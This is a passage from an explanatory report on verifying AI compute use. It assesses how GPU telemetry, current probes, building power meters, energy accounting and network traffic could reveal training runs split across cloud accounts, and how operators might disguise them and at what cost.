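*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals that would still work even if neither the server nor the chip could be trusted. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, since a chip busy with something else takes longer. Three of the paper's four kinds of puzzle keep part of the chip working continuously, which uses extra power and slows the customer's own jobs.

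The fourth tests memory and runs only occasionally. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's slower memory to make room, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip, the model displaced some of the test data and the delay was easy to see.

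This method could help a verifier check whether a supposedly idle chip is really idle, but it wouldn't reveal what a busy chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as a way to detect training, but Monfared and colleagues tested it alongside inference, without any training jobs. They set no threshold for raising an alarm, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate. The test data would also occupy three-quarters of the memory of a common 80-gigabyte H100, which few paying customers would accept.

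### A probe on the power cable

An external sensor that the operator can't tamper with avoids the problem of false counters. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and measures changes in current from the magnetic field. They attached it to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

The 930 recordings without disguises cover 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 states unrelated to AI, such as sorting data or sitting idle. Each language model performed inference and three kinds of training. A pair of random forests first classified each recording as AI work or other activity, then classified the AI work as training or inference. On language models absent from the forests' training data, accuracy was 97% and the macro-F1 score was 0.955.

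Macro-F1 guards against a weakness of plain accuracy. About 55% of the recordings were training, so a program that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time without having learned anything. The F1 score for a class combines its precision P, the share of recordings given that label that deserve it, with its recall R, the share of recordings deserving the label that receive it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

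Macro-F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A program that always answered "training" would score 0.71 on that class and zero on the other two, for a macro-F1 of 0.24.

The very fast sampling was unnecessary. With about 38,000 readings a second, the forests were still right nearly 95% of the time. Almost all the useful information was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. A verifier could therefore use cheaper recording equipment, but someone would still have to fit a probe inside each server and protect it.

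Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four types of disguise on all 17 language models, which added 680 recordings. Unlike Rahman and Tajdari, they also report how much the disguises slowed training, measured in tokens per second on four of the models.

| General type of disguise | Training speed lost | Detected before refitting | Detected after refitting on the other three types | Detected after refitting on all four, on new language models |
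|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with an extra detection rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals that reflect differences among the language models. Breaking up the update cut the developer's training speed by up to 56% and did not hide the training. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect. Its update took up only about 1% of the five-second recording, so it barely affected figures calculated over the whole recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for a single short dip in current with the low frequencies typical of an update. They tuned the rule to cause no extra false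 alarms on one set of recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had kept aside.

In a real run, a buyer who lost 28% of training speed would need about 4,000 chips to do the work of 2,900, and one who lost 69% would need about 9,400. The slowdown figures come from fine-tuning fairly small models on one chip, so they are only a rough guide. LoRA is also a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch, because it changes only a small fraction of the parameters. LoRA is a more serious problem for rules that count fine-tuning, as California's SB 53 does.

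Detection was easier in these tests than it would be in a data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, which a verifier recording at random times couldn't guarantee for jobs with long steps. Their inference workloads only processed input text, whereas a chatbot also generates text. All the recordings came from the same chip.

### Checking what the operator declared

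Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead that the operator declare the work, the verifier record what that work looks like on the operator's chips, and anything that later looks different raise an alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) appears to report the first test of this idea with an external sensor.

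Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. This method repeatedly divides the data at random and treats a recording as unusual if a few divisions are enough to isolate it. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their five-second windows exceeded it.

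The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training under five types of disguise, although it was built without any examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating tokens and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson also ran it continuously through a day of recordings, with an alarm starting only when it flagged three of five successive windows. The day included 188 usable episodes of training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes and were hidden between stretches of inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

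The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during token generation, which lasted less than half an hour, too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour. The disguises were also easier to detect than they might have been, because Kimpson didn't include diluted LoRA, which had caused problems for both earlier classifiers, or an operator who adapted to the detector.

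The method works only if the recordings of declared work are complete and honest. When Kimpson tried a version based only on token generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so inspectors would quickly notice that the recordings were incomplete. A subtler mistake was more dangerous. When Kimpson added idle time to the recordings that set the threshold, but not to those that fitted the detector, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working properly.

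An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training during the inspectors' visit. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the best-hidden run. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so testing it with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. Inspectors would also need to visit more than once, because a detector calibrated on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of honest token generation on other days.

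An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip ran test programs unrelated to AI, such as large matrix multiplications, which scored in the same range as training. Under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, inspectors would have good reason to investigate undeclared work of either kind. In an ordinary cloud, customers change their software whenever they like, so a provider that investigated every alarm would be investigating most of its customers.

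Kimpson's data also allow a rare test of whether a classifier developed in one laboratory works on recordings from another. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published recordings and applied them to the new ones. The version trained on disguises detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The version trained without disguises made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but it completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Some of this may come from differences in equipment, since the rebuilt forests reached a macro-F1 of only 0.891 on the original recordings. Even so, a provider shouldn't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for its own customers without first testing the classifier on their normal work.

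### Ten correct verdicts

If a provider solves these problems and correctly classifies all ten buyers in the example as training, it can set aside the customers who are serving chatbots or simulating the weather. That leaves far fewer pairs of accounts to compare. Splitting a run doesn't seem to make the classification harder. Rahman and Tajdari could recognise training from the counters of individual chips sharing work with others, at least within one server.

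The provider can also improve its estimate of each buyer's training compute. If the classifier shows that an account trained for 60 of the 100 days and served a finished model for the other 40, the upper limit on its training compute falls from 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting compute structuring depends on this sorting, because it adds up only the jobs that could belong to a training run. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method would fail if customers could easily disguise training as other work.

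But the ten buyers have little reason to disguise their training. Many companies train models, and a model that used 10^25 FLOP is well below the SB 53 threshold. Each buyer can truthfully say that it is training a model of that size. It would also pass a check like Kimpson's, because training would be part of the declared work. The developer then avoids the 28% to 69% loss of speed and only has to hide that the ten jobs are one. Disguising the training makes more sense under a rule that bans or licenses training at much lower levels, such as the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP.

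Even if an inspector correctly identifies training on every machine, they still can't tell whether ten buyers are splitting one large run or are unrelated companies training separate models. The readings from one chip include its power draw and the amount of data passing through its PCIe connection, but not where the data goes or whose updates come back. A chip working on one-tenth of a large run goes through the same forward pass, backward pass and update as a chip training a small model by itself.

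The readings behind the verdicts might still hint at whether the ten buyers' clusters are working on the same training run. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a provider could tell whether all ten were training the same type of network, but this would be weak evidence because unrelated companies often use the same published designs. The timing of weight updates could be stronger evidence, since ten clusters would be unlikely to update at the same moments for weeks by coincidence. Counters read once a second are too slow to show this timing when each step takes about a second, but a current probe is fast enough. The provider would have to compare recordings from several clusters, made with closely synchronized clocks. None of the four papers reports a test of whether two recordings came from the same training run.

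## Finding a synchronised run in a building's power draw

A current probe on a supply cable measures one chip, so covering all ten buyers would take 29,000 probes. A facility meter at the input of a rack, row or building measures everything behind it. It loses almost all the detail about individual chips, but it can register the rhythm of a synchronous run's iterations, because the power draw of all the chips rises and falls together. If ten buyers' chips work on one synchronous run, they share that rhythm regardless of how the rental contracts are arranged.

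### Why training has a rhythm

The chips draw nearly full power during the forward and backward passes, and less while they exchange corrections, because much of their circuitry is idle then. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle to study whether AI data centres could destabilise the electricity grid. In the model, which is based on published measurements, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, or 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz). Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. For the example run's 29,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, that is a swing of about 6 megawatts roughly once a second.

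Engineers at Meta have since reported such swings at a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). When one training job occupies most of the chips, the swings add up across the whole site and could endanger the grid or damage the site's own electrical equipment. The racks peak within milliseconds of each other, so a cycle of about a second remains visible in the site's total power draw. Earlier cloud measurements, summarised in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), are consistent with this. Training jobs peaked together and left only about 3% of the available power unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

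It is less certain that a frontier run's cadence is near 1 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings with periods from one second to a few tens of seconds. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) cites measured steps of about two to six seconds.

The example run shows why a large run might have a slow cadence. At one step a second, it would take 8.6 million steps in 100 days, with about 2 million tokens in each. If the developer put 16 million tokens in each step instead, a step would last eight seconds and the cadence would be 0.12 Hz, which is outside the 0.3 to 1.7 Hz range that the detector described below searches.

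### A simulated building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to find this rhythm in a facility's meter readings. They tested it on simulated power traces because high-resolution measurements from real sites are hard to obtain. Ko and Zhu had the same difficulty, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of chip power recordings, also describes open data of this kind as limited.

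Any power trace can be broken down into cycles of different frequencies, and its spectrum shows how strong each one is. A perfectly regular training run would produce a thin spike at its cadence, with weaker spikes at multiples of it. Real steps vary in length, which widens the spike. If each step's length varies at random by about 10%, a spike at 1 Hz becomes about 0.06 Hz wide, which engineers would still call narrow.

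The line also moves, because one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a slow drift to Ko and Zhu's model.

In each simulated building, one large job takes 90% of the AI power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is training in some traces and inference in others, and the detector has to tell which from five minutes of readings. Simulated inference has no steady rhythm because the server adds and removes users' requests at every step. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made its power draw vary more than training's within the frequencies of interest, but that variation is spread over many frequencies instead of concentrated in a spectral line. They devised the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against measured power.

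### Following a line that moves

A drifting line spreads over many frequencies, so it no longer stands out as one tall spike in the spectrum of the whole trace. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method called Viterbi tracking from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where researchers also look for a faint tone whose frequency drifts.

The tracker cuts the five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the spectrum of each. These spectra, side by side, form a spectrogram, which is a grid of time against frequency. The grid has 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide.

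The next step turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. If S(k, j) is the strength of the variation in frequency bin k during frame j, then the contrast L is

L(k, j) = ln [S(k, j) / median of S in frame j].

A bin with typical strength for its frame has a contrast of 0, and a bin ten times as strong has a contrast of about 2.3. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in the building's demand from looking like a line.

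The tracker then looks for the best path across the map, choosing one bin in each frame. It adds up the contrast along the path and subtracts a penalty for every change of frequency:

V = (1/J) × max { Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| }.

Here J is the number of frames, k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving one bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths. V is therefore the average contrast along the best path, minus the penalty for its moves between bins.

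The penalty separates a wandering line from scattered noise. Following a line with a contrast of 2.3 into the next bin incurs a penalty of only 1, so the path still gains by staying with it. Noise also produces bright spots, but at unrelated frequencies, and a jump of ten bins to reach the next one would incur a penalty of 10. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm avoids listing them by keeping only the best path into each bin at each frame.

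Even a trace of pure noise has a best path, so the tracker needs a threshold. To set it, Kimpson and colleagues scored simulated buildings in which the large job was inference and chose the value of V that only 1% of them exceeded. The threshold was about 0.91, so a path has to average roughly two and a half times the typical strength, after penalties, to exceed it. An example inference trace in the paper scored 0.73.

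### How often it works, and the meter it needs

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected every training trace at drifts up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A test for a fixed spike detected 98% without drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. Each rate comes from 200 traces with training and 200 without.

These rates apply to single five-minute windows at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 windows, so an innocent building would set off about three false alarms daily. A verifier therefore can't act on an alarm from a single window. Kimpson and colleagues also tested the tracker over whole days.

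A fairly modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, even at 20 readings a second, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out in the average. At two readings a second, a cadence above 1 Hz appears as a line at a false, lower frequency, but the tracker still finds it there. A meter that filters out these false lines would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

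Existing instruments may not meet this standard. At Meta's site, the power supplies in each rack report one-second averages, and the monitoring system stores a value every few seconds. In the tests that *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes, the cloud company Nebius supplied rack readings every 20 seconds and every minute. A verifier would probably have to install its own meters, but it wouldn't need one for every chip.

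### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows how the tracker works and changes the training schedule to defeat it. They tested eight types of disguise at different strengths, for a total of 46 settings, and also tested a second form of the most successful disguise. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings.

| General type of disguise | Lowest detection rate per window | Measured cost |
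|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between steps | 76% | 159% more time for the same tokens |
| Drifting pace | 97% | 356% more time at a setting that hid 71% of windows from simpler tests |
| Raising power during the exchange phase | 100% | Upper limits only |
| Slipping the timing, moving the cadence within the search range, softening power changes, or mixing with other jobs | 100% | Not measured |
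| Extreme variation in the work per step | 45% | No lost time, but 267% more compute to learn as much |
| A second form of work variation | 27% | No expected loss of time, but 93% more compute to learn as much |

The mixing test doesn't show that the tracker could find a large run using 20% of a building's power if the rest went to running chatbots. The run's share fell as low as 20% in the test, but the other jobs were training and fine-tuning, which produced lines of their own. Those lines may have helped to set off the tracker.

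Varying the work per step blurs the cadence without leaving the chips idle, so it doesn't reduce the number of tokens they process each day, but it does make those tokens less useful. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard model of training in which the progress from one step is B / (B + B_noise), where B is the amount of data in the step and B_noise is a property of the model and its training data. Once B is much larger than B_noise, doubling the data adds little progress, so a schedule with a few very large steps wastes part of its data.

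They measured this waste by training a small language model of 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. With the two forms of work variation, training took 267% and 93% more compute to reach the same loss, the standard measure of prediction error. Adjusting the training settings to suit the second form reduced its extra compute to 81%.

The overhead could be quite different at frontier scale. The formula predicts an overhead of 163% for the first form on this small model, well below the measured 267%, and its prediction falls to 53% for the largest value of B_noise considered. Hiding a model that can make good use of very large steps would add less overhead.

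If the 93% figure held for the example run, the developer would need about 56,000 chips to finish in 100 days, or 193 days to finish with the original 29,000. The extra operations would also count as training compute, so the developer would need 19 or 20 buyers to keep each at about 10^25 FLOP. Masking the rhythm would therefore make the purchases easier to detect.

Watching for longer catches many of the runs that a single window misses. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each form of work variation and combined the evidence from successive windows, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole run. They flagged every run using the first form within six hours. For the second form, which hid the run in 73% of individual windows, they flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably go undetected however long the verifier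 watched, because at some cadences the evidence did not build up over time.

### Innocent rhythms and smoothed power

The tracker detects a rhythm, but other machines and programs have rhythms too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads other than model training, including a power controller that cycles on and off, a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, and a chatbot service whose requests arrive in regular waves. They ran three classifiers on the traces, all using more information than the tracker's score alone. Each classifier labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

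One of the five loads performed every part of a training step and then discarded the update. A power meter could not distinguish this load from training, because the physical work is the same. A developer trying to hide has no reason to run it, but the controller and the chatbot service could cause an honest operator to be investigated.

Some of these rhythms come from the hardware. In measurements of a single Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the card's power management produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the lines their instruments produce and ignore signals that match. A verifier could do the same for each building, although an operator who knew the list could move the training cadence to a frequency the verifier ignores.

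The alarm is also too general for a commercial cloud, because many customers train models lawfully. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that, when the rules permit smaller runs, a verifier must also find out which run a line belongs to and how large that run is.

A synchronised run may also show no spectral line if the data centre smooths its power draw, which data centres have good reasons to do. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes possible grid-connection rules that would limit how strongly a large load may oscillate. Under such rules, a steady draw would be normal. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for rack power supplies, uses filters and batteries to turn millisecond swings into changes spread over 30 seconds or more. With such racks, a building's meter would register very little of a one-second cycle.

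Partial smoothing interferes less with detection. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) notes that linear smoothing, which treats every cycle in the same way, leaves a periodic load's fundamental frequency unchanged. The smoothing only weakens the line at that frequency. Since the tracker compares each frequency with its neighbours, smoothing the whole search range equally should have little effect until the meter's own noise hides the line. Smoothing concentrated on the cadence does more damage. When Kimpson and colleagues removed 90% to 100% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

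They didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. To counter such a battery, they suggest moving the meter, or adding another, between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the batteries are inside the racks, as in EasyRider, the verifier needs many more meters, placed closer to the chips.

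With the method Meta uses, even a meter placed next to the chips would record a flat load, because the chips themselves draw steady power. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that runs meaningless calculations on the chips to fill the gaps while training waits for data. It can make an otherwise idle chip draw almost 800 watts, and it backs off when it competes with the training job. They report that it removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster and slowed the workload by less than 3%.

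This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that hiding a run requires a large overhead. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, raising the power during the exchange phase never hid the run from the tracker, but Meta's software appears to do much the same thing at a real site with a small fraction of the overhead of work variation. The two results may be compatible, because Ardestani and colleagues wanted to protect electrical equipment and don't report whether a sensitive search of the spectrum could still find a line after smoothing. The tracker needs to be tested on power traces smoothed in this way. Until then, a verifier shouldn't treat the lack of a line as evidence that nobody is training.

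Asynchronous training is another gap, since chips that don't wait for one another have no common rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues exclude it from their main tests. In low-communication training, each distant group of chips can keep its own rhythm, so a meter at one site might record a line unrelated to those at the other sites.

### One line behind several tenants

The ten buyers could plausibly share a building. Meta's planning figures allow 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of 16 H100s, so 29,000 chips would need about 32 megawatts, slightly more than the figure for one of the five buildings at its site. A single meter could then measure the ten buyers' combined power draw.

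When ten groups of chips train separate models, their power swings sometimes coincide and sometimes cancel. The total fluctuation grows roughly as the square root of N for N independent jobs of equal size, but as N for N groups of chips working in step. Le Roux Tardif derives both results. Kimpson and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that, as a cluster grows, a synchronous run should stand out more clearly from the fluctuations caused by the chips' own power controllers.

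With Ko and Zhu's 30% drop, the power draw of one buyer's chips swings by about 0.6 megawatts. Ten unrelated buyers would typically produce a combined swing of about 1.9 megawatts, usually spread over ten different cadences. Ten buyers sharing a run would produce a swing of 6.1 megawatts at one cadence.

A line larger than any single tenant could produce would therefore suggest that several tenants are working together. This is an inference from the physics. Kimpson and colleagues did not test it, and their simulated buildings contain one dominant job and no separate tenants. The tracker's score measures only how clearly a line stands out, so the provider would have to measure the size of the swing in megawatts and compare it with its record of how many chips each tenant rents.

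The comparison would also have to allow for tenants whose power swings unusually far. An H100 swinging between its 700-watt rating and about 100 watts at idle would vary by 600 watts, nearly three times the 210 watts in the example. A single buyer's 2,900 chips could then produce at most 1.7 megawatts. The 6.1-megawatt line is far above that limit, but two buyers sharing a run would produce only 1.2 megawatts, which one of them could have produced alone. On these assumptions, the comparison can reveal a shared run only when at least three equal buyers combine.

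Ten unrelated jobs with nearly the same cadence could also exceed 1.7 megawatts occasionally, when their swings happened to coincide, but they would soon drift out of step. A single high reading is therefore weak evidence, and the provider should look for a line that stays above the limit for hours.

Separate meters would provide better evidence. Each buyer needs about 3.2 megawatts, close to the rating of one main switchboard at Meta's site, so a meter on each switchboard could come close to measuring a single buyer. The provider could then check whether the ten lines have the same frequency and move together.

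A shared frequency alone would be weak evidence. Ko and Zhu's range of cadences is only 16 of the tracker's bins wide, so if unrelated jobs fell evenly across it, about one pair in 16 would share a bin by chance. Ten buyers form 45 pairs, of which around three would match. With 100 buyers, about 300 pairs would match.

Changes in the cadence should be much more distinctive. If a hot chip in one buyer's cluster delays a synchronous run, all ten lines slow down at the same moment, while unrelated runs slow down at other times. This drift makes a line harder to detect, but it could help match the lines to each other if the meters' clocks agree. The same comparison could work between buildings if the buyers train synchronously across them.

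Power management might offer a still clearer test. Ardestani and colleagues explain that slowing even one chip in a synchronous job makes the others wait, which lowers their power draw too. Suppose a provider slows one buyer's chips whenever a switchboard nears its limit. If a second buyer's draw on another switchboard repeatedly falls at the same times, the two are probably in the same run. A provider could look for such cases in its existing records without interfering with anyone's work, although one-second averages would show only fairly long slowdowns.

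Some shared rhythms have an innocent explanation. Le Roux Tardif shows mathematically that unrelated jobs could synchronise if they share a power limit. When total demand is high, the power controls slow all the jobs down, so each job's timing depends on the others. In his model, controls that react quickly push the jobs out of sync, while a delay of more than half a cycle can bring them into sync. Jobs with very similar cadences are the most likely to synchronise.

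His evidence comes from theory and simulation, with no measurements from a data centre. He proposes checking it with an experiment that runs two jobs under one power limit. In the meantime, a provider should give more weight to matching lines from tenants who don't share a power limit or cooling system. Even a good match wouldn't identify the developer behind the buyers.

### Counting computation from energy

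The size of a power swing is also a poor guide to how many operations a run has performed. Total energy seems a more natural measure, because every operation uses electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a companion paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), calculates how much computation an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter, and finds that the meter alone is a poor constraint.

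The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, the average ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for short integers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for long numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible. The number format accounts for most of this 25-fold range. Even within one common 16-bit format, the average varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the data.

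An operator can take advantage of this range by declaring an honest job and running it on data that use little energy. The verifier has to accept that the same job might have used much more, and the operator can spend the difference on hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount that could escape notice as β, measured in units of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format:

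β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ.

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared job uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy used per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy used per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't calculating, and γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one.

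Based on the measurements, when the declared job uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers, the first limit is about 2.14h + 0.26 and the second is 2(1 − h). The two are equal when the declared job uses 42% of the machine (h = 0.42), which gives β = 1.16. The hidden work can exceed one whole machine because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues also ran real pairs of jobs on an A100, one honest and one cheating, that used the same total energy. The cheating jobs hid up to 0.41 machines' worth of work. They doubt that anyone could train a frontier model from scratch with 8-bit integers. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the pessimistic limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

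A verifier can lower the limit further with other information.

| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the ones above | Most work that could be hidden, in machines |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
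| The chip was loaded and running throughout | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which a power meter can't measure and no deployable method yet provides. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The third row is an assumption about what a cheat would want to run, and a less demanding calculation that was still useful would weaken it.

Even the lowest figure allows a lot of computation in a large building. For the example's 29,000 chips over 100 days, 0.059 of full capacity is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. This is a rough estimate, because the measurements come from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out the limit for a whole facility.

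Because the ten buyers can declare all their work truthfully, energy accounting would mainly help a regulator who has already linked their accounts and wants to add up the compute. For 16-bit training, the uncertainty in energy per operation leaves a range of about a factor of two for the total. This is only slightly better than the estimate from billing records, which overstated the example run by two and a half times. The run's true total is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, so the range would almost certainly include California's threshold, and the regulator would need training records or trustworthy chip counters to show that the developer had crossed it.

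## Reading traffic and topology inside one provider's network

If all ten buyers rent from one cloud company and train synchronously, their machines must exchange corrections over the company's equipment at every step. This traffic is more direct evidence of a shared run than matching power curves, because unrelated customers have little reason to send each other terabytes every few seconds. How easily the company can notice the traffic depends on which of its networks the buyers use.

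### How engineers wire a training cluster

A typical H100 server holds eight chips connected by NVLink, whose traffic never reaches a switch outside the server. Each chip usually has its own network card for reaching other servers. In *Managing InfiniBand networking*, Crusoe, a smaller cloud provider, lists eight such cards for its H100 servers and a total of 3,200 gigabits per second, or 400 per card. Microsoft lists the same speed for each connection on its H100 machines.

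These cards form a fast network, separate from the ordinary one that carries storage and internet traffic. The fast network normally uses InfiniBand or RoCE, which both support remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets one machine write directly into another's memory without going through the operating system.

Servers in the same rack, or in a few neighbouring racks, share a leaf switch. Each leaf switch connects to several spine switches, which carry traffic between leaves. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a performance model for AI clusters, calls this arrangement a fat tree or Clos network. One buyer's 2,900 chips fill about 363 servers, so even a legitimate run of that size sends a lot of traffic through the spine.

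O'Gara and colleagues point out that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so no single switch has a record of the whole cluster. Management software can show an operator the full layout, but they doubt that a regulator could rely on it without making tampering easy. These limits matter less when a provider is investigating its own tenants, because the provider runs the switches and can combine their records.

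### What a training step looks like to a switch

Chips exchange data through collective operations, which are standard routines that involve a whole group of chips. In the table, n is the number of participants and S is the amount of data. The entries for the first three operations apply when the software arranges the participants in a ring, a common method.

| Operation | What each participant has at the end | Who sends to whom | Amount each participant sends |
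|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce-scatter | The summed corrections for its own slice of the model | Each to the next in the ring | S × (n − 1)/n |
| All-gather | Every participant's slice | Each to the next in the ring | S × (n − 1)/n |
| All-reduce | The summed corrections for the whole model | Each to the next in the ring | 2S × (n − 1)/n |
| All-to-all | A different piece of data from every other participant | Everyone to everyone | Depends on the data |

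An all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so it moves twice as much data as either one alone. Data parallelism uses it to average gradients after the backward pass. Mixture-of-experts models use all-to-all to send tokens to the experts that will process them, so the amounts of data sent vary from step to step. Pipeline parallelism mostly sends data from one chip to the next without involving a group.

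In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate S, the size of the corrections, as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. For the example run, S is 2 terabytes, the same as the weights. Once each of the ten buyers has added up the corrections inside its own cluster, ten totals remain. Combining them in a ring requires each buyer to send 2 × 2 × 9/10 = 3.6 terabytes per step, or about 10 gigabytes per server.

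Data-parallel traffic also makes up most of the traffic that leaves the servers. *MonkeyTree* (2026), which proposes moving jobs between machines to relieve congestion, reports that on 128 chips, data-parallel traffic was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for Llama3-70B and 29.4 times as large for GPT3-175B.

Training traffic is very regular. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) explains that the model and its parallel layout determine which machines communicate, how much they send and in what order, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is random in its details. Training traffic also arrives in bursts. It is so repetitive that in *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026), skipping the steady stretches made a simulation of GPT training 120 times faster, with an average error of only 1% in transfer times. A real shared network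 would be messier, since other customers' jobs compete for the same links. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) studies this kind of interference and also notes that each way of dividing the work produces its own set of collective operations.

Inference is less likely to produce such an exchange between buyers. According to *RAPID-LLM*, inference largely repeats the communication of the forward pass, and data parallelism requires no communication during that pass. Ten copies of a trained model can therefore answer users' questions without averaging anything.

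### Whether two accounts can share the fast network

Cloud providers isolate tenants on the fast network, mainly for security. Their documentation suggests that separate accounts can share it only if someone explicitly links them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its fast network the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). Each customer sets up a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside Amazon's. According to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, EFA traffic cannot cross between VPCs or between Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region.

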